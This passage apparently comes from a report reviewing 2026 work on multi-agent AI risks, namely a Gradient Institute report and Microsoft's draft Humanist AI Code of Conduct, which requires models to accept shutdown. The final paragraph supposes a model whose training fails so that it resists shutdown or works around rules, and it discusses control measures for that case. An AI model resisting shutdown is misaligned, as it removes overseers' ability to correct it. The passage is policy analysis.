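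Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government. The report concentrates on what happens when agents from different organisations meet. It distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. An organisation can do less by itself in each successive setting.

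That sharpens the Field Guide's question of who should act. If AdGent bought its advertising space through an exchange with shared rules, the exchange could require IDs and reliable descriptions of websites. On the open internet, the marketing firm could do little more than restrict its own agent. Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk and where nobody currently can, but they don't make policy recommendations. Their focus on interactions resembles the Field Guide's, though that isn't evidence that it influenced them.

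Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. Daws reported in *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) that the company was consulting on constraints for training and deploying its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

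In the Field Guide's terms, this is partly an attempt at control through alignment. A model that reliably accepts shutdown would be easier to control, but if the training fails, the model won't follow the rule, so Microsoft would still need an off switch that works whether or not the model accepts shutdown. The draft resembles the Field Guide's proposals, but there is no established link between them, and Fayyaz's job in Responsible AI at Microsoft isn't evidence that she worked on the draft.
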